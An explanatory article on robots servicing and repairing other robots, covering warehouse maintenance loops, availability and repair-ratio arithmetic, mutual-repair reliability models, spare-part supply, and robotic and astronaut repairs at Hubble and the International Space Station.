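# Robots maintaining robots and the prospect of self-sustaining industrial systems

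## What it takes for machines to keep machines running

Robotic maintenance is the use of machines to service, repair and rebuild other machines. Examples range from charging docks for warehouse robots to spacecraft that refuel satellites and designs for factories that would build copies of themselves. The most ambitious goal is a self-sustaining industrial system, a collection of machines that keeps itself running, replaces what it loses and perhaps grows, all without human labour. Nobody has built one, though engineers have automated many pieces of the work. Much of the interest has come from places where human workers are expensive or in danger. Freitas and Zachary (1981) gave those two reasons for automating their self-replicating lunar factory as far as possible, in a design that came out of a NASA summer study.

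On Earth, people still do most of the work of keeping machines running, even when the machines are robots.

### A worn wheel

AutoStore's R5 warehouse robot runs on rails across the top of a grid of stacked bins and lowers a gripper to lift out the bin it needs. The rubber on the aluminium rims of its driving wheels wears down. Getting a robot with a bad wheel back to work takes six steps: detect the fault, diagnose it, obtain the part, reach the robot, exchange the wheel, and test the result. These steps form the maintenance loop, which is closed when none of them needs a person.

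Software does much of the detecting. According to AutoStore's *Reliability* page, the company's fleet software tracks each module's usage and creates a work order when it passes a set threshold. Usage is only a proxy for wear, so the work order is in effect a request for an inspection. Faults that disturb the robot's movement also generate error codes in an event log.

Early detection matters more for a robot in a fleet than for one working alone. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on faults in robot swarms, compares removing robots as they deteriorate with leaving them to run until they shut down. The robots that shut down became obstacles to the healthy ones.

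Error codes narrow the search for a fault, but a person still has to inspect the robot. For errors that keep stopping the system, Merkle's *AutoStore Level 1 Troubleshooting* has the customer's staff check the wheels and track sensors for dirt, check for loose connections, and then take the robot off the grid for a closer look. If that fails, they call Kardex, the company that supports the installation. Möller's *Preventive Maintenance Procedures for AutoStore R5 Robots* has technicians check the wheels for scuffs, dry rot, and rubber coming away from the rim, and replace only those that show a problem.

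A site can keep replacement wheels in a locker, but people stock the locker, and they depend on a supplier, a delivery network and a factory that can bond rubber to aluminium.

Robots and people share the work of getting a robot out for service. In the normal procedure described in Möller's *Adding and Removing a Robot from the AutoStore*, the robot drives itself to an exit point. A person then opens a door and holds down two keys while the robot rolls out into the service area. They have three minutes to finish before the whole system stops. If the robot is stuck on the grid, a person halts the system, rides out to it on a service vehicle and pushes it back. Other robots have no such tracks to return on, and one option is to take the workshop to them. *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* (James, 2026) reports a scheme of this kind for humanoids.

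The exchange itself is entirely manual and involves fiddly steps that are easy to miss. On a different mobile robot, Omron's LD, a single screw holds the drive wheel, but the screw is secured with threadlocker, a glue for screws. Before removing it, the technician pushes a pin into a hole to keep the suspension springs compressed. A repair robot would have to find the hole, insert the pin, loosen the glued screw without stripping its head, and keep hold of the washer.

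Testing is the most automated step after detection. Once the R5 is back on the grid, a person starts a calibration and the robot drives short loops in every direction to align its wheels and sensors. According to Möller, this typically takes 10 to 20 loops, with a limit of 80. If the calibration succeeds, the robot goes back to work without further help. If it fails twice, a person takes the robot out again. After a collision, Kardex's *Robot Crash Response* requires the robots involved to stay out of service until Kardex's own staff have investigated the root cause.

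So machines do most of the work at the two ends of this loop, and people do the middle. The upkeep of Amazon's Proteus, a robot that carries carts of packages, is divided in a similar way. Proteus finds a charger and docks by itself about every two hours. Every 13 weeks, according to Amazon, technicians take it apart, clean its cameras and wheels, run diagnostics and replace any faulty parts.

### Servicing, repair, replacement and manufacture

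Servicing is the planned upkeep of a working machine, such as charging, refuelling, cleaning and changing a worn wheel before it fails. It is the easiest kind of maintenance to automate because the task is known in advance, so the designer can put the charger at a fixed spot and shape the plug to suit.

Repair restores a machine that has failed or been damaged. It requires everything that servicing does, plus a diagnosis, a wider range of tools and a way to reach the machine wherever it stopped.

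Replacing a whole unit avoids part of that difficulty. Designers build the machine from replaceable units, so that whoever does the work can swap one without first finding the exact fault. Pio, whose storage systems use the same R5 robots, treats the whole robot as the replaceable unit. Under the procedure in Pio's *Robot Swap*, the warehouse keeps running while a trained customer adds a fresh robot to the grid, brings the old one down on a lift, disconnects its batteries, straps it to a pallet and sends it back.

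This is simpler than a repair for the person in the warehouse, but it requires more support elsewhere: a stock of complete robots, transport in both directions, and a workshop that can handle the returned ones. American military maintenance has the same layers. The federal regulation in PocketLaw's *Maintenance levels* (2013) places swapping replaceable units at the lowest of three levels, which covers work on the equipment itself that needs no specialised training. Repairing the removed units belongs to the second level and is done in designated shops or by field teams. The third level is overhaul at a major repair facility or shipyard.

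The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) places the manufacture of parts in the third and deepest level of maintenance, along with complete rebuilding (which industry calls remanufacture). It notes that this work takes more extensive shops and more skilled staff than the first two levels. Even the depots that do this work buy their metal, their electronics and most of their machine tools. Making a robot's wheel takes rubber, aluminium, a mould and a press, and making its processor board takes a chip plant. A system's closure is how much of all this it can supply for itself. A robot that could change every part of another robot might still have a closure near zero.

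A fleet of robots with no factory to supply spare parts could keep running for a while by taking parts from some machines to fix others, but it would get smaller with each repair. The US Department of Defense (2024) calls this practice cannibalization and requires its services to authorise and document every case.

### How often machines fail, and how long they stay down

Two quantities describe how well a maintenance loop works. One is mean time between failures, or MTBF. The standard definition, in Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), is the expected operating time from one failure to the next, and the term applies only to repairable items. The other is mean time to repair, or MTTR. Availability, the share of time that a machine is fit to work, follows from the two. In the form that NCHRP, a US highway research programme, gives:

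A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

For one run of the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, the facility's *Run Statistics by Week in FY-26* (2026) gives an MTBF of 41.29 hours and an availability of 95.4%. By the formula, the average fault took about two hours to clear, since 41.29 / (41.29 + 2) is roughly 0.954. Halving the repair time to one hour would raise availability to 97.6%, and so would doubling the time between failures, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two. A designer can therefore raise availability with sturdier parts or faster repair.

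Availability depends on what counts as repair time. *Availability*, a NASA note by Adams, distinguishes inherent availability, which counts only the time spent on corrective work, from operational availability, which also counts scheduled maintenance, administrative delay and the wait for parts. If each fault at the X-ray source also meant waiting a week for a component, availability would fall to about 20%, even though the machine would be as reliable as before. Equipment in orbit or on the Moon can wait far longer. If a fault is never repaired, long-run availability falls to zero, however reliable the machine is.

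Manufacturers' figures need care for the same reason. AutoStore advertises an MTBF above 3,000 hours, but its *Module FAQs General* defines this as the time between failures of the system, so it is a poor guide to how long a robot lasts, let alone a wheel. AutoStore's *The new standard in reliable fulfillment* adds that trained staff on site recover from failures in under five minutes. With those two numbers, the formula gives an availability of 99.997%, or about a quarter of an hour of downtime a year, but the company's own uptime figures are 99.7% and 99.8%. At 99.7%, a system that fails every 3,000 hours would be down for about nine hours each time. The uptime figures probably include stoppages that the other two numbers leave out. The five-minute recovery also depends on having a trained person in the building.

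### Hands, remote control and supervision

"Autonomous" can describe arrangements that differ in how humans are involved. People may work on the machine by hand, as the technician changing the wheel does. They may control a robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Or they may supervise, watching while the machine carries out the task by itself and stepping in if it goes wrong.

All three can occur in the upkeep of one warehouse. The wheel change is manual. Holding down two keys to bring the R5 through the door is a minimal form of teleoperation, in which the robot handles its own motion and the person permits it from moment to moment. The vacuum robot in Kardex's *Remove dust and debris from your AutoStore grid to ensure maximum uptime* works under supervision, cleaning the grid while operators follow a map of the finished cells on a screen and decide when to stop it. It makes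 more sense to grade each step of the loop than to call a whole machine autonomous or not.

Teleoperation lets people work from off site, which is very useful in orbit, but an hour of robot work may still take an hour of a skilled person's attention. Supervision can require less labour per robot because one person can watch many machines, but a site that adds enough robots may still need more staff. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, has ten times as many robots as a typical site and, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported, needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering than older buildings. If both comparisons are with the same kind of site, Shreveport needs only about an eighth as much of this labour per robot.

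### Why self-repair is not self-replication

Replacing the technician with a robot would move the problem along a step, since the repair robot wears out too. One response is to ask for a system that looks after itself, and here two ideas are easy to run together. Freitas and Zachary pulled them apart by starting from a "unit machine", the smallest working system that can carry out a given function and would lose it if divided further. They distinguished five things such a machine might do:

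- Production: it turns useful inputs into useful outputs and remains unchanged. Every working machine does this.
- Replication: it manufactures a complete physical copy of itself.
- Growth: it adds to its own mass while keeping to the original design.
- Evolution: it becomes more complex in structure or function, by adding, removing or altering subunits.
- Repair: it works on itself, for instance by replacing or rearranging subunits, without any increase in the number of machines, their designed mass or their complexity.

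Repair starts from a machine that mostly works. An R5 with a suitable arm and a locker full of wheels could in principle change its own wheels for years without being able to build a frame, a motor or a computer. Replication has to cover every part, including the ones that never break, as well as the instructions. In the scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann sketched, as Freitas and Zachary recount it, a machine picks parts out of a "sea" of spares, assembles a duplicate, and finally copies its own memory tape into the duplicate, which would be useless without it.

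A machine that can copy itself can't necessarily repair itself, or vice versa. A population of machines that could copy but not repair themselves would persist as long as each one made, on average, at least one working copy before it broke down. If they could repair but not copy themselves, they would last until the spares ran out, and they could not replace a machine that was destroyed. Von Neumann's machine also shows that the ability to replicate doesn't guarantee a supply of parts, since it builds its copies from parts that someone has put in the sea around it.

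The definition of repair covers only what a machine does to itself, so a robot that fixes a different robot is, strictly, engaged in production. If the two robots count as one system, the same act is self-repair. Freitas and Zachary cite such a design by the theorist Richard Laing, in which an automaton has two parts that can each examine and reconstruct the other. Whether a system maintains itself therefore depends on where its boundary is drawn, and a wide enough boundary would include the technician, the parts supplier and the chip plant.

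Forecasts about AI depend on the same boundary. Ajeya Cotra argues that AI systems could outlast humanity only if they could maintain, repair and eventually replace the physical infrastructure they run on. So when a machine is said to maintain other machines, the question is which steps of the loop machines actually did and what people outside the system still provided.

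## Who repairs the repair robots

A robot that repairs other robots wears out as they do. LINK, a spacecraft built for servicing, itself broke down. Such cases suggest an argument, the maintenance regress, that machines can never do without human repairers:

1. Every robot eventually needs repair.
2. Only a person or a robot can repair it.
3. A robot that does repairs is still a robot, so it needs a repairer too.

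The chain of repairers then either goes on for ever or ends with a person.

A robot might be able to make limited repairs to itself. In 2019, a Japanese group had a robot tighten one of its own screws. Roberts (2023) notes in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots* that this technique would work only on non-critical components.

If two robots can repair each other, they don't need an endless series of other robots to repair them. A similar regress once seemed to rule out machines that copy themselves. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of the 1980 NASA study, describes the objection that a machine could never inspect the organ it inspects with. The proposed solution is to give the machine several such organs and divide the inspection among them.

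Robots that can repair one another logically avoid the need for an endless series of repairers, but the arrangement can still fail in practice. The repairs might take more hours than the robots have, or all the robots might be broken at once. They might also meet a fault that none of them can diagnose, or run out of parts.

### How much work the repairs create

Let m, the maintenance ratio, be the hours of repair work that one hour of robot operation creates. Suppose a site needs the output of 1,000 robots and m is 0.2. Those robots create enough repair work for 200 more, which create work for another 40, which create work for 8, and so on. The series never ends, but it adds up to only 1,250 robots. In general, if the site needs the output of W robots and has N in total, then N = W + mN, which gives:

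N = W / (1 − m)

The extra 250 robots can repair the 1,000 and each other, so they don't need to be organized into ranks that each repair the one before. At m = 0.9 the site needs 10,000 robots, 9,000 of them for repairs, and at m = 0.95 it needs 20,000. At m = 1 or above, the robots create at least as much repair work as they could do if they did nothing else, so a bigger fleet doesn't help.

The repair hours in m are hours of work by robots. If technicians spend 5 hours on repairs for every 100 hours that a robot runs, and robots take five times as long to do the same repairs, m is 0.25. If they take twenty times as long, m is 1 and the scheme is impossible.

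Repair work also has to count as operating time, because it wears out the repairer. In *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, Bererton and Khosla (2002) modelled the productivity of teams with and without repair, and found scenarios in which the ability to repair was unlikely to help. In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu (2005) objected that this model assumed repair had no drawbacks. In their model, a robot that stops to fix a teammate delays its assigned task and raises its own chance of failure.

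The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that repairers are never idle. The standard tool is the machine-repairman model from queueing theory, in which a fixed number of machines fail at random and wait their turn for a repairer. If robots fail every 1,000 hours on average and each repair takes 10 hours, one repairer looking after 50 robots is busy about half the time, and a broken robot is out of action for about 19 hours. With 100 robots, the repairer is busy 92% of the time, and a broken robot is out of action for about 82 hours.

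Planners therefore allow for some idle time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) works out how robots might maintain clusters of computer-carrying spacecraft, and has the robots work only 60 to 70% of their available hours. At 65%, the site with m = 0.2 would need about 385 repair robots instead of 250, assuming that idle robots don't wear out.

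### What failure records suggest about m

Robots that repair robots are so rare that there don't seem to be good measurements of m, the hours of repair work a robot needs per hour of operation. Downtime gives a rough substitute. If one repairer worked the whole time a robot was down, m would equal the mean time to repair divided by the mean time between failures. Stancliff and colleagues cited research from 2003 in which field robots were unavailable about half the time. If all that downtime had been repair work, m would have been 1, the limit at which robots could keep each other running. Much of it was probably waiting, so m would have been lower, but such robots were still poor candidates for maintaining each other.

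Newer figures are better, at least indoors. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised a packing task for most of a working day. They had 30 fault incidents in 660 robot-hours, or one per 22 robot-hours. Only nine began with hardware, such as a joint, battery or sensor. Most were short, and together they took up 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total. If all of that time counts as repair work, m is about 0.013. If robots were ten times slower at repairs than the staff, m would be about 0.13, and a site needing 1,000 working robots would need about 1,150 in total.

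That number is encouraging, but one day is too short to show how joints and gearboxes wear out, and it leaves out scheduled servicing. People were also present throughout to reset the workspaces and watch for danger.

Outdoor results vary more. In the final field campaign of *MOSAIC* (2026), which used a mixed team of robots, technical problems kept a four-legged Spot robot inactive for 31.8% of the mission. Troubleshooting took up about 19.5% of the operator's measured workload. The robot in *ALFRED* (2026), by contrast, completed every monthly forest survey for a year and needed only a new battery to restore its endurance. But it worked on only 29 days, which left people plenty of time to service it between visits.

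Very little reliability data is available for humanoids. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, a market-research page, no maker has disclosed a mean time between failures. The best endurance figure on the page is 1,250 operating hours over eleven months, for Figure 02 at BMW. We can't calculate m from that figure because we don't have the number of failures or the hours spent fixing them.

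Turyshev's design allows an estimate of m for robots built to be repaired by other robots. For each megawatt of computing, it has 12 major robot units, each with a failure rate of 0.1 a year. Repairing them takes about 10 to 24 of the yearly total of 560 to 700 robot-hours, so m is roughly 0.02 to 0.035. Planned replacement of robot parts could raise m to about 0.08. The failure rates are design targets that no such system has yet met in orbit.

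None of these numbers is close to 1, so a well-designed fleet probably wouldn't fail for lack of repair labour. The bigger uncertainty is how much slower robots would be than people at awkward repairs.

### Two robots that repair each other

Robots that repair one another can no longer do so if all of them are broken at the same time, even if they normally have labour to spare. In the smallest case, a pair, each working robot fails at a rate of *a* per hour and repairs its broken partner at a rate of *b* per hour, so a repair takes 1/*b* hours on average. Let T₂ be the expected time until both are down, starting with both working, and T₁ the expected time starting with one already down.

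With both working, either may fail, so the first failure comes after 1/(2a) hours on average:

T₂ = 1/(2a) + T₁

With one down, the next event comes after 1/(a + b) hours on average. With probability b/(a + b) it is a completed repair, which puts both robots back to work. Otherwise the second robot fails and the process ends. So:

T₁ = 1/(a + b) + [b/(a + b)] × T₂

Substituting this into the first equation and solving gives:

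T₂ = (3a + b) / (2a²)

If two robots repair each other, each fails on average once every 1,000 hours, and repairs average 10 hours, the pair lasts an average of 51,500 hours, or nearly six years, before both are broken at once. Without repair, the average would be 1,500 hours.

When repairs take much less time than the average time between failures, the result is close to b/(2a²). Doubling the time between failures makes the pair last about four times as long, while halving the repair time only doubles its life. Both improvements raise availability by the same amount, so a designer who looked only at availability would undervalue sturdy parts.

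Adding more robots helps a great deal, as long as their failures are independent. The middle column below extends the calculation to larger groups that fix one robot at a time. The last column adds a fault that disables every robot at once and occurs every 10,000 hours on average.

| Robots | Mean time until all are down | With a shared fault every 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 910 hours |
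| 2 | 51,500 hours (6 years) | 8,400 hours |
| 3 | 1.7 million hours (200 years) | 9,900 hours |
| 4 | 44 million hours (5,000 years) | just under 10,000 hours |

The calculation assumes that a robot is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its ten-thousandth. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) offers slight support for a constant rate, because operators' interventions roughly followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that a constant rate produces. But these were mostly brief corrections by a safety operator, so they provide little evidence about worn parts. Turyshev warns that machines installed together can reach the end of their lives together, causing a surge of repairs, and recommends staggering replacements.

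However many robots the group has, its expected life is finite. *Kinematic and tessellation models of self repair* (Löfgren, 1962) reached a related result for automata, or idealised machines, in which every part is exposed to errors. An automaton whose inputs and outputs must be in fixed places has a finite life even if it repairs itself. Without that restriction an infinite life is possible, but such automata also reproduce, much like a growing biological society. A fixed group of robots can last a very long time, but a group has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if it can also replace members that are beyond repair.

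### Faults that robots share

The last column of the table is more realistic because bad firmware, a defective batch of motors or a power cut can stop every robot in a group, leaving none to make repairs. If such a fault occurs every 10,000 hours on average, adding robots cannot raise the average time before the whole group stops above 10,000 hours.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that four of the 96 robots stopped within two minutes of each other when host memory ran out, and none came back before the run ended more than an hour later. Nineteen of the 30 incidents began with computing or networking, which robots are most likely to share.

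Turyshev considers a crew of four repair robots, each available 95% of the time, any two of which can handle critical repairs. If the robots fail independently, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. A shared fault that disables the whole crew for just 0.1% of the time roughly triples the share of time when fewer than two are available.

Most of the remedies keep robots different from one another or apart. Turyshev proposes sending each software update to a small part of the system first, and giving the robots independent power and recovery firmware. The design also includes rails, winches and tow points that work without power, and at least one spare robot kept switched off. The spare can survive a bad update because it never receives it.

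### Identical robots, specialists and the faulty diagnoser

Each robot in the pair above could do any repair that its partner could. If A can repair B but B can't repair A, repairs end permanently when A first fails, after an average of 1,000 hours instead of 51,500. A team of specialists may have many such weak points.

Shi and Veres (2021) point out in *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* that each robot needs a simpler set of repair skills if all the robots are identical. However, identical robots also have the same design flaws. Some specialized robots may be needed anyway, since an arm big enough to replace a radiator panel may not fit inside an equipment bay. Turyshev's compromise is to give different machines overlapping skills. Fixed arms repair the mobile robots, and mobile robots bring parts to the arms, which can also reach into each other's work areas.

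Shi and Veres call a team self-maintaining at robustness level k if it can identify and replace every faulty module whenever no more than k are faulty at once. A team that loses its last working manipulator usually can't replace any modules, even if it can still identify every fault.

Identifying faults is just as essential, and it is easiest when a robot fails completely. Shi and Veres have each robot broadcast a regular signal, so that the others can detect when it goes silent. A robot that is still broadcasting but has a faulty sensor is harder to catch. If each robot in the pair misses 5% of its partner's faults, and those faults are never repaired, the average time until both are down falls from 51,500 hours to about 9,400.

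The worst fault is one in the diagnoser, which may then pass a broken robot as healthy or reject a working one. In theory, a machine can check even its own diagnostic parts. In *Automation self-reference*, Laing (1977) designed an abstract machine that could inspect itself and store a complete description of its structure in one of its parts. One version starts by building a separate analyser, which moves over the original machine and reports each component's type and position. *Theoretical Background* explains that the machine can then compare this report with its stored design and, in some cases, repair the differences.

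Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) points out that self-inspection gets harder as machines become more complex, or if they can't stay still during it. It is most practical when every part has a readable serial number. In a denser machine, sensors may be unable to reach the inside. This favours robots made of a few labelled modules. Even so, Davis, in *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair* (2016), knew of only three projects in which a team of robots with different kinds of modules could repair one of its members. In one of them, described in Bererton and Khosla's *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (2001), a person operated the repairing robot remotely.

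Even a low failure rate per repair leaves many hard cases at scale. Turyshev expects about 400 routine operations a year for each megawatt, so a gigawatt facility would have 400,000. If the resident robots completed 99.9% of them, including retries with other tools and other robots, 400 a year would still need outside help. Retrying helps little if the cause is a bent latch that stops every robot in the same way. A visiting spacecraft would attempt the repair next, and then a person, so this design still relies on people, though much less often.

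### Where the parts come from

Every calculation so far assumes that a replacement part is available. The pair that lasts 51,500 hours completes 100 repairs on average before both robots are down. If each repair uses one part, a locker with 50 parts would probably be empty in about three years. The group of three would need more than 5,000 parts over its expected life of 200 years.

A few spares can be very valuable on a short mission. Stancliff and colleagues considered a planetary mission in which two robots must both be working after six days of driving, with a required success rate of 99.999%. Two robots without spares would succeed 99.676% of the time. Adding either a third robot or a single spare module, with the ability to fit it, would meet the requirement, and the module would be much cheaper to send to Mars. The example slightly overstates the benefit of repair because its spare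 can replace any module that fails, whereas a real team would need one of each kind.

On a long mission, total consumption matters more. Turyshev's orbital robots would use about 120 kilograms of replacement units per megawatt each year just to repair themselves, not counting planned replacements. A workshop that successfully refurbishes 80% of removed units still needs one new unit for every five failures.

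Mutual repair therefore moves the regress from labour to manufacture. The robots need a factory, the factory's machines need parts, and making those parts takes more machines. Freitas and Zachary showed that this regress has the same arithmetic as m. If making each part requires adding, on average, less than one new part to the system, the list of parts eventually closes, except for any that the designers choose to import. At one or more, the list grows without limit. Industry on Earth as a whole meets the condition for closure, since it makes the machines that make all its other machines. Freitas and Zachary left open the question of how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

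## Repair by astronauts and by robots at Hubble and the Space Station

Spare parts for machines in orbit come from Earth, except for a few printed aboard the International Space Station. Repairs to the station and the Hubble Space Telescope are therefore weak evidence about whether robots could supply their own parts, but good evidence about how hard the parts are to fit. Astronauts and robots have both done repairs on the station, sometimes on the same type of part. In 2004 NASA also planned to send a robot to Hubble to do work originally assigned to astronauts.

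### Instruments that slide out

Space shuttle crews visited Hubble five times between 1993 and 2009. The first crew added optics to correct the blur from a misshapen mirror. By 2002, four crews had replaced nearly all the key components except the original mirrors and the support structure, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005). By 2004, Hubble was producing calibrated data at 33 times its original rate. The fifth crew installed two more instruments and new batteries and gyroscopes, and repaired two broken instruments.

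Hubble's designers had planned for these visits. Handrails line the doors of the instrument bays, according to *Hubble Instruments Slated for On-Orbit 'Surgery'* (2008), and the instruments slide in and out on guide rails, like drawers. To exchange one, an astronaut opens the doors, disconnects the cables, releases the bolts, slides the old instrument out and parks it in a holding fixture. The astronaut then installs the new one by reversing the steps. Because each instrument is replaced as a unit, nobody has to open it.

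Even this is delicate work. The National Research Council reported that some clearances were half a centimetre, and one type of guidance sensor has a mirror at its front end that a slight knock could damage. Crews had trouble with a set of bay doors on the first visit, and on some visits they found bent connector pins and used spare cables to bypass them.

### The instrument with 111 screws

The Space Telescope Imaging Spectrograph, or STIS, splits light into its component wavelengths. Astronauts installed it in 1997, and its power supply failed in August 2004. The 2009 crew had to replace one circuit board inside the instrument to revive it. Justin Cassidy, an engineer on the project, told Universe Today that nobody had ever imagined opening an instrument in orbit to pull out a board.

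The cover over the board had 111 small screws that, once undone, could have drifted into the telescope or the exposed electronics. ESA/Hubble's *New Tools and Procedures* describes two tools that engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center made for the job. One was a power screwdriver that turned fast but with little force, to avoid breaking the screws. The other was a plate that fitted over the cover and trapped each screw as it came out. The astronauts could then lift away the cover, plate and screws together.

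But first they had to remove a handrail blocking the plate, and one of its bolts had stripped. Staff at Goddard quickly worked out a procedure, and the astronaut Mike Massimino bent the handrail until it broke off. The spacewalk lasted 8 hours and 2 minutes, according to NASA's *STS-125 MCC Status Report #13*. Reaching the board was harder than exchanging it, which only meant taking out the old one and clicking the new one into place.

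### The robot NASA planned to send

NASA had cancelled this fifth visit in January 2004, less than a year after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew. It then asked the Hubble team at Goddard whether a robot could do the work. The team planned to launch an uncrewed spacecraft that would find Hubble, catch it with a long grapple arm, and dock at its rear. A two-armed robot would then install new gyroscopes and two new instruments. A module with fresh batteries and a rocket motor would stay attached so that NASA could eventually steer the telescope safely down. The rest of the spacecraft would leave with the old hardware.

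Much of this equipment already existed. The grapple arm was essentially the shuttle's arm, and the two-armed robot was based on Dextre, which the Canadian company MD Robotics had built for the Space Station but had not yet flown. The panel rated the hardware for the servicing tasks as fairly low risk, the software as medium risk, and using computer vision to control the arms as high risk.

People on the ground would have supervised the robot and controlled it remotely, with signals taking up to two seconds to make the round trip through relay satellites. The panel thought the repairs would be very tedious but feasible in principle if operators commanded short, scripted movements and checked the result of each one. Catching Hubble would have been harder because both spacecraft could move before a command arrived. The grapple arm would have had to make the catch by itself, which no robot had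 done in comparable conditions.

The panel had several other objections:

- **Schedule.** The team allowed 39 months for development. Past missions of similar complexity suggested about 65.
- **Cost.** The team estimated close to $1 billion, while an independent NASA estimate came to more than $2 billion.
- **Hubble's design.** The telescope lacked the visual targets and fixtures that would help a robot to find its position and get a grip. Its insulation had also deteriorated, so it might no longer match the computer model that the robot would use.
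- **Surprises.** A robot could carry only the tools and parts that planners had thought to pack. Every shuttle crew had run into unplanned problems at Hubble.

The panel put the risk of failing to get three more years of science from Hubble at about 80% with the robot and 30% with astronauts. These figures include the risk of arriving too late, so the difference between them doesn't reflect dexterity alone. The panel expected Hubble to run short of working gyroscopes in 2007, more than two years before the robot was likely to launch. It compared the missions qualitatively because it had no full risk assessment from NASA for either.

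NASA cancelled the robotic mission and sent the shuttle. The panel was too pessimistic about the gyroscopes, since Hubble was still observing in 2009, but its worry about surprises was justified. In September 2008, weeks before the planned launch, a unit that handled the telescope's science data failed. NASA postponed the flight and added a replacement to the crew's tasks. A robotic mission might also have been able to replace the unit, if the replacement was a simple box and there was time to write and test a new procedure. The stripped bolt would have been much harder for a robot to deal with, because the crew discovered it during the repair.

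### Hubble since the last visit

Nobody has replaced a part on Hubble since 2009. Software has made up for some of the worn-out hardware. The 2005 panel thought science would be impossible with only one working gyroscope, but in 2024 NASA began pointing the telescope with just one, keeping another in reserve.

Hubble has no engine to raise its orbit, which atmospheric drag has lowered from 583 km in 2002 to about 470 km. NASA estimates a 50% chance that the telescope will re-enter the atmosphere by December 2033, as Popa (2026) reports in *NASA asks companies to boost or retire Hubble before its 2033 re-entry*. In October 2026 the agency asked companies how they might raise the telescope, service it or bring it down safely. Any mission would have to fly by 2032, and NASA has set aside no money for one. Rabie (2026) reports in *Hubble Could Get a New Lease on Life* that the agency's interest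 in raising Hubble also depends on cutting the telescope's operating costs.

Robots have a better chance of getting the job this time because the shuttle has retired and SpaceX plans to retire its Crew Dragon capsule by 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, expects robotics companies to respond. Free-flying spacecraft have also docked with satellites since the panel wrote its report, although a startup's attempt to rescue NASA's smaller Swift observatory failed in 2026. To raise Hubble's orbit, a robot would have to catch the telescope but not open any of its doors, so it could extend Hubble's life without doing any of the work astronauts did inside.

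### Too much work for spacewalkers

The case for robots at the Space Station began with the amount of maintenance it was expected to need. In 1990, a NASA panel under Bill Fisher and Charles Price studied exterior maintenance of Space Station Freedom, the design that later became the International Space Station. The panel estimated that it would take between 2,282 and 3,276 hours of spacewalking a year, against NASA's goal of 500. If those figures count each astronaut's hours separately, and two astronauts go out for six hours at a time, the higher one means 273 spacewalks a year. The International Space Station needed fewer than 300 in its first 25 years, including those for assembly.

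The comparison is not a fair test of the forecast, because NASA redesigned the station heavily after 1990. Even at the time, *Space Station* (1992), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found NASA's maintenance estimates unreliable, partly because methods of predicting failures were limited. GAO still expected more work outside the station during assembly than spacewalkers could handle, and warned that a large backlog might build up.

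Fisher and Price recommended controlling the station's robots from the ground to save the crew's time. An advisory committee complained in NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1991) that the agency was doing too little to find out whether this was feasible. NASA had made more progress on the parts that robots would handle. It had drafted standards for handles that a robot could grip, with a small one for units of up to 250 pounds (113 kg) and an H-shaped one for units of 100 to 1,200 pounds (45 to 544 kg). It had also defined visual markings to help robots line up with them. However, the committee found that few of the replaceable units were yet compatible with robots.

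### How Dextre exchanges a part

The station's outside robots form a single system with three main parts. Canadarm2 is a jointed arm about 17 metres long that can grip with either end, so it can move around the station end over end. Dextre is a smaller, two-armed robot that often works from the tip of Canadarm2. The mobile base carries both along rails on the station's frame. Controllers in Houston and at the Canadian Space Agency near Montreal operate Dextre, usually without help from the crew.

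In August 2011 Dextre replaced a failed part of the station for the first time, as the Canadian Space Agency (2011) reported. The part was a circuit-breaker box, of a type that fails from time to time and that only spacewalkers had exchanged before. An exchange of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. Controllers trace the fault to a particular box, plan the robot's movements and rehearse them in simulation.
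2. Canadarm2 carries Dextre to collect a spare and then to the failed unit.
3. Dextre grips a fixture on the station with one hand to steady itself.
4. Its other hand takes hold of the unit, undoes the bolt with a built-in motorised wrench, and pulls the unit straight out.
5. Dextre puts the old unit in a holder, lines up the spare with the help of cameras and force sensors, slides it in and tightens the bolt.
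6. Controllers switch on the new unit and check that it works.

This is the drawer principle again, with a handle and bolt that suit a robot's hand. The robot fits the part, but people still notice and diagnose the fault, plan the repair and judge the result.

Dextre has also practised on hardware not designed for robots. The Robotic Refueling Mission was a box on the outside of the station with copies of the valves, caps and wires found on ordinary satellites, which were never meant to be refuelled. In 2013 Dextre used special tools to cut the wires, unscrew the caps and pump in 1.7 litres of ethanol. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *Robot, heal thyself* (2014), this made it the first robot to refuel a mock satellite in space. So a robot can sometimes handle an awkward fitting, at least if engineers know exactly what it looks like and can build tools for it. The box was also fixed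 in place, so Dextre didn't have to catch it first, as it would a free-flying satellite.

### The robot system repairs itself

In May 2014, Dextre replaced two cameras on its own robotic system, one on Canadarm2 and one on the mobile base. This is the closest the station has come to robots maintaining robots. The camera near Canadarm2's elbow had been sending hazy pictures, which made it harder for controllers to follow the arm's movements.

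Dextre had to reach a camera at the elbow of Canadarm2, the arm that was carrying it. Canadarm2 therefore folded back on itself until Dextre was next to the camera, as the Canadian Space Agency explained in messages that Gizmodo reproduced. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Robotic Arm Is About To Repair Itself in Space*, the plan was for Dextre to fetch a new camera from the Japanese laboratory, Kibo, and move the hazy one to a less critical position, where it would still be of some use.

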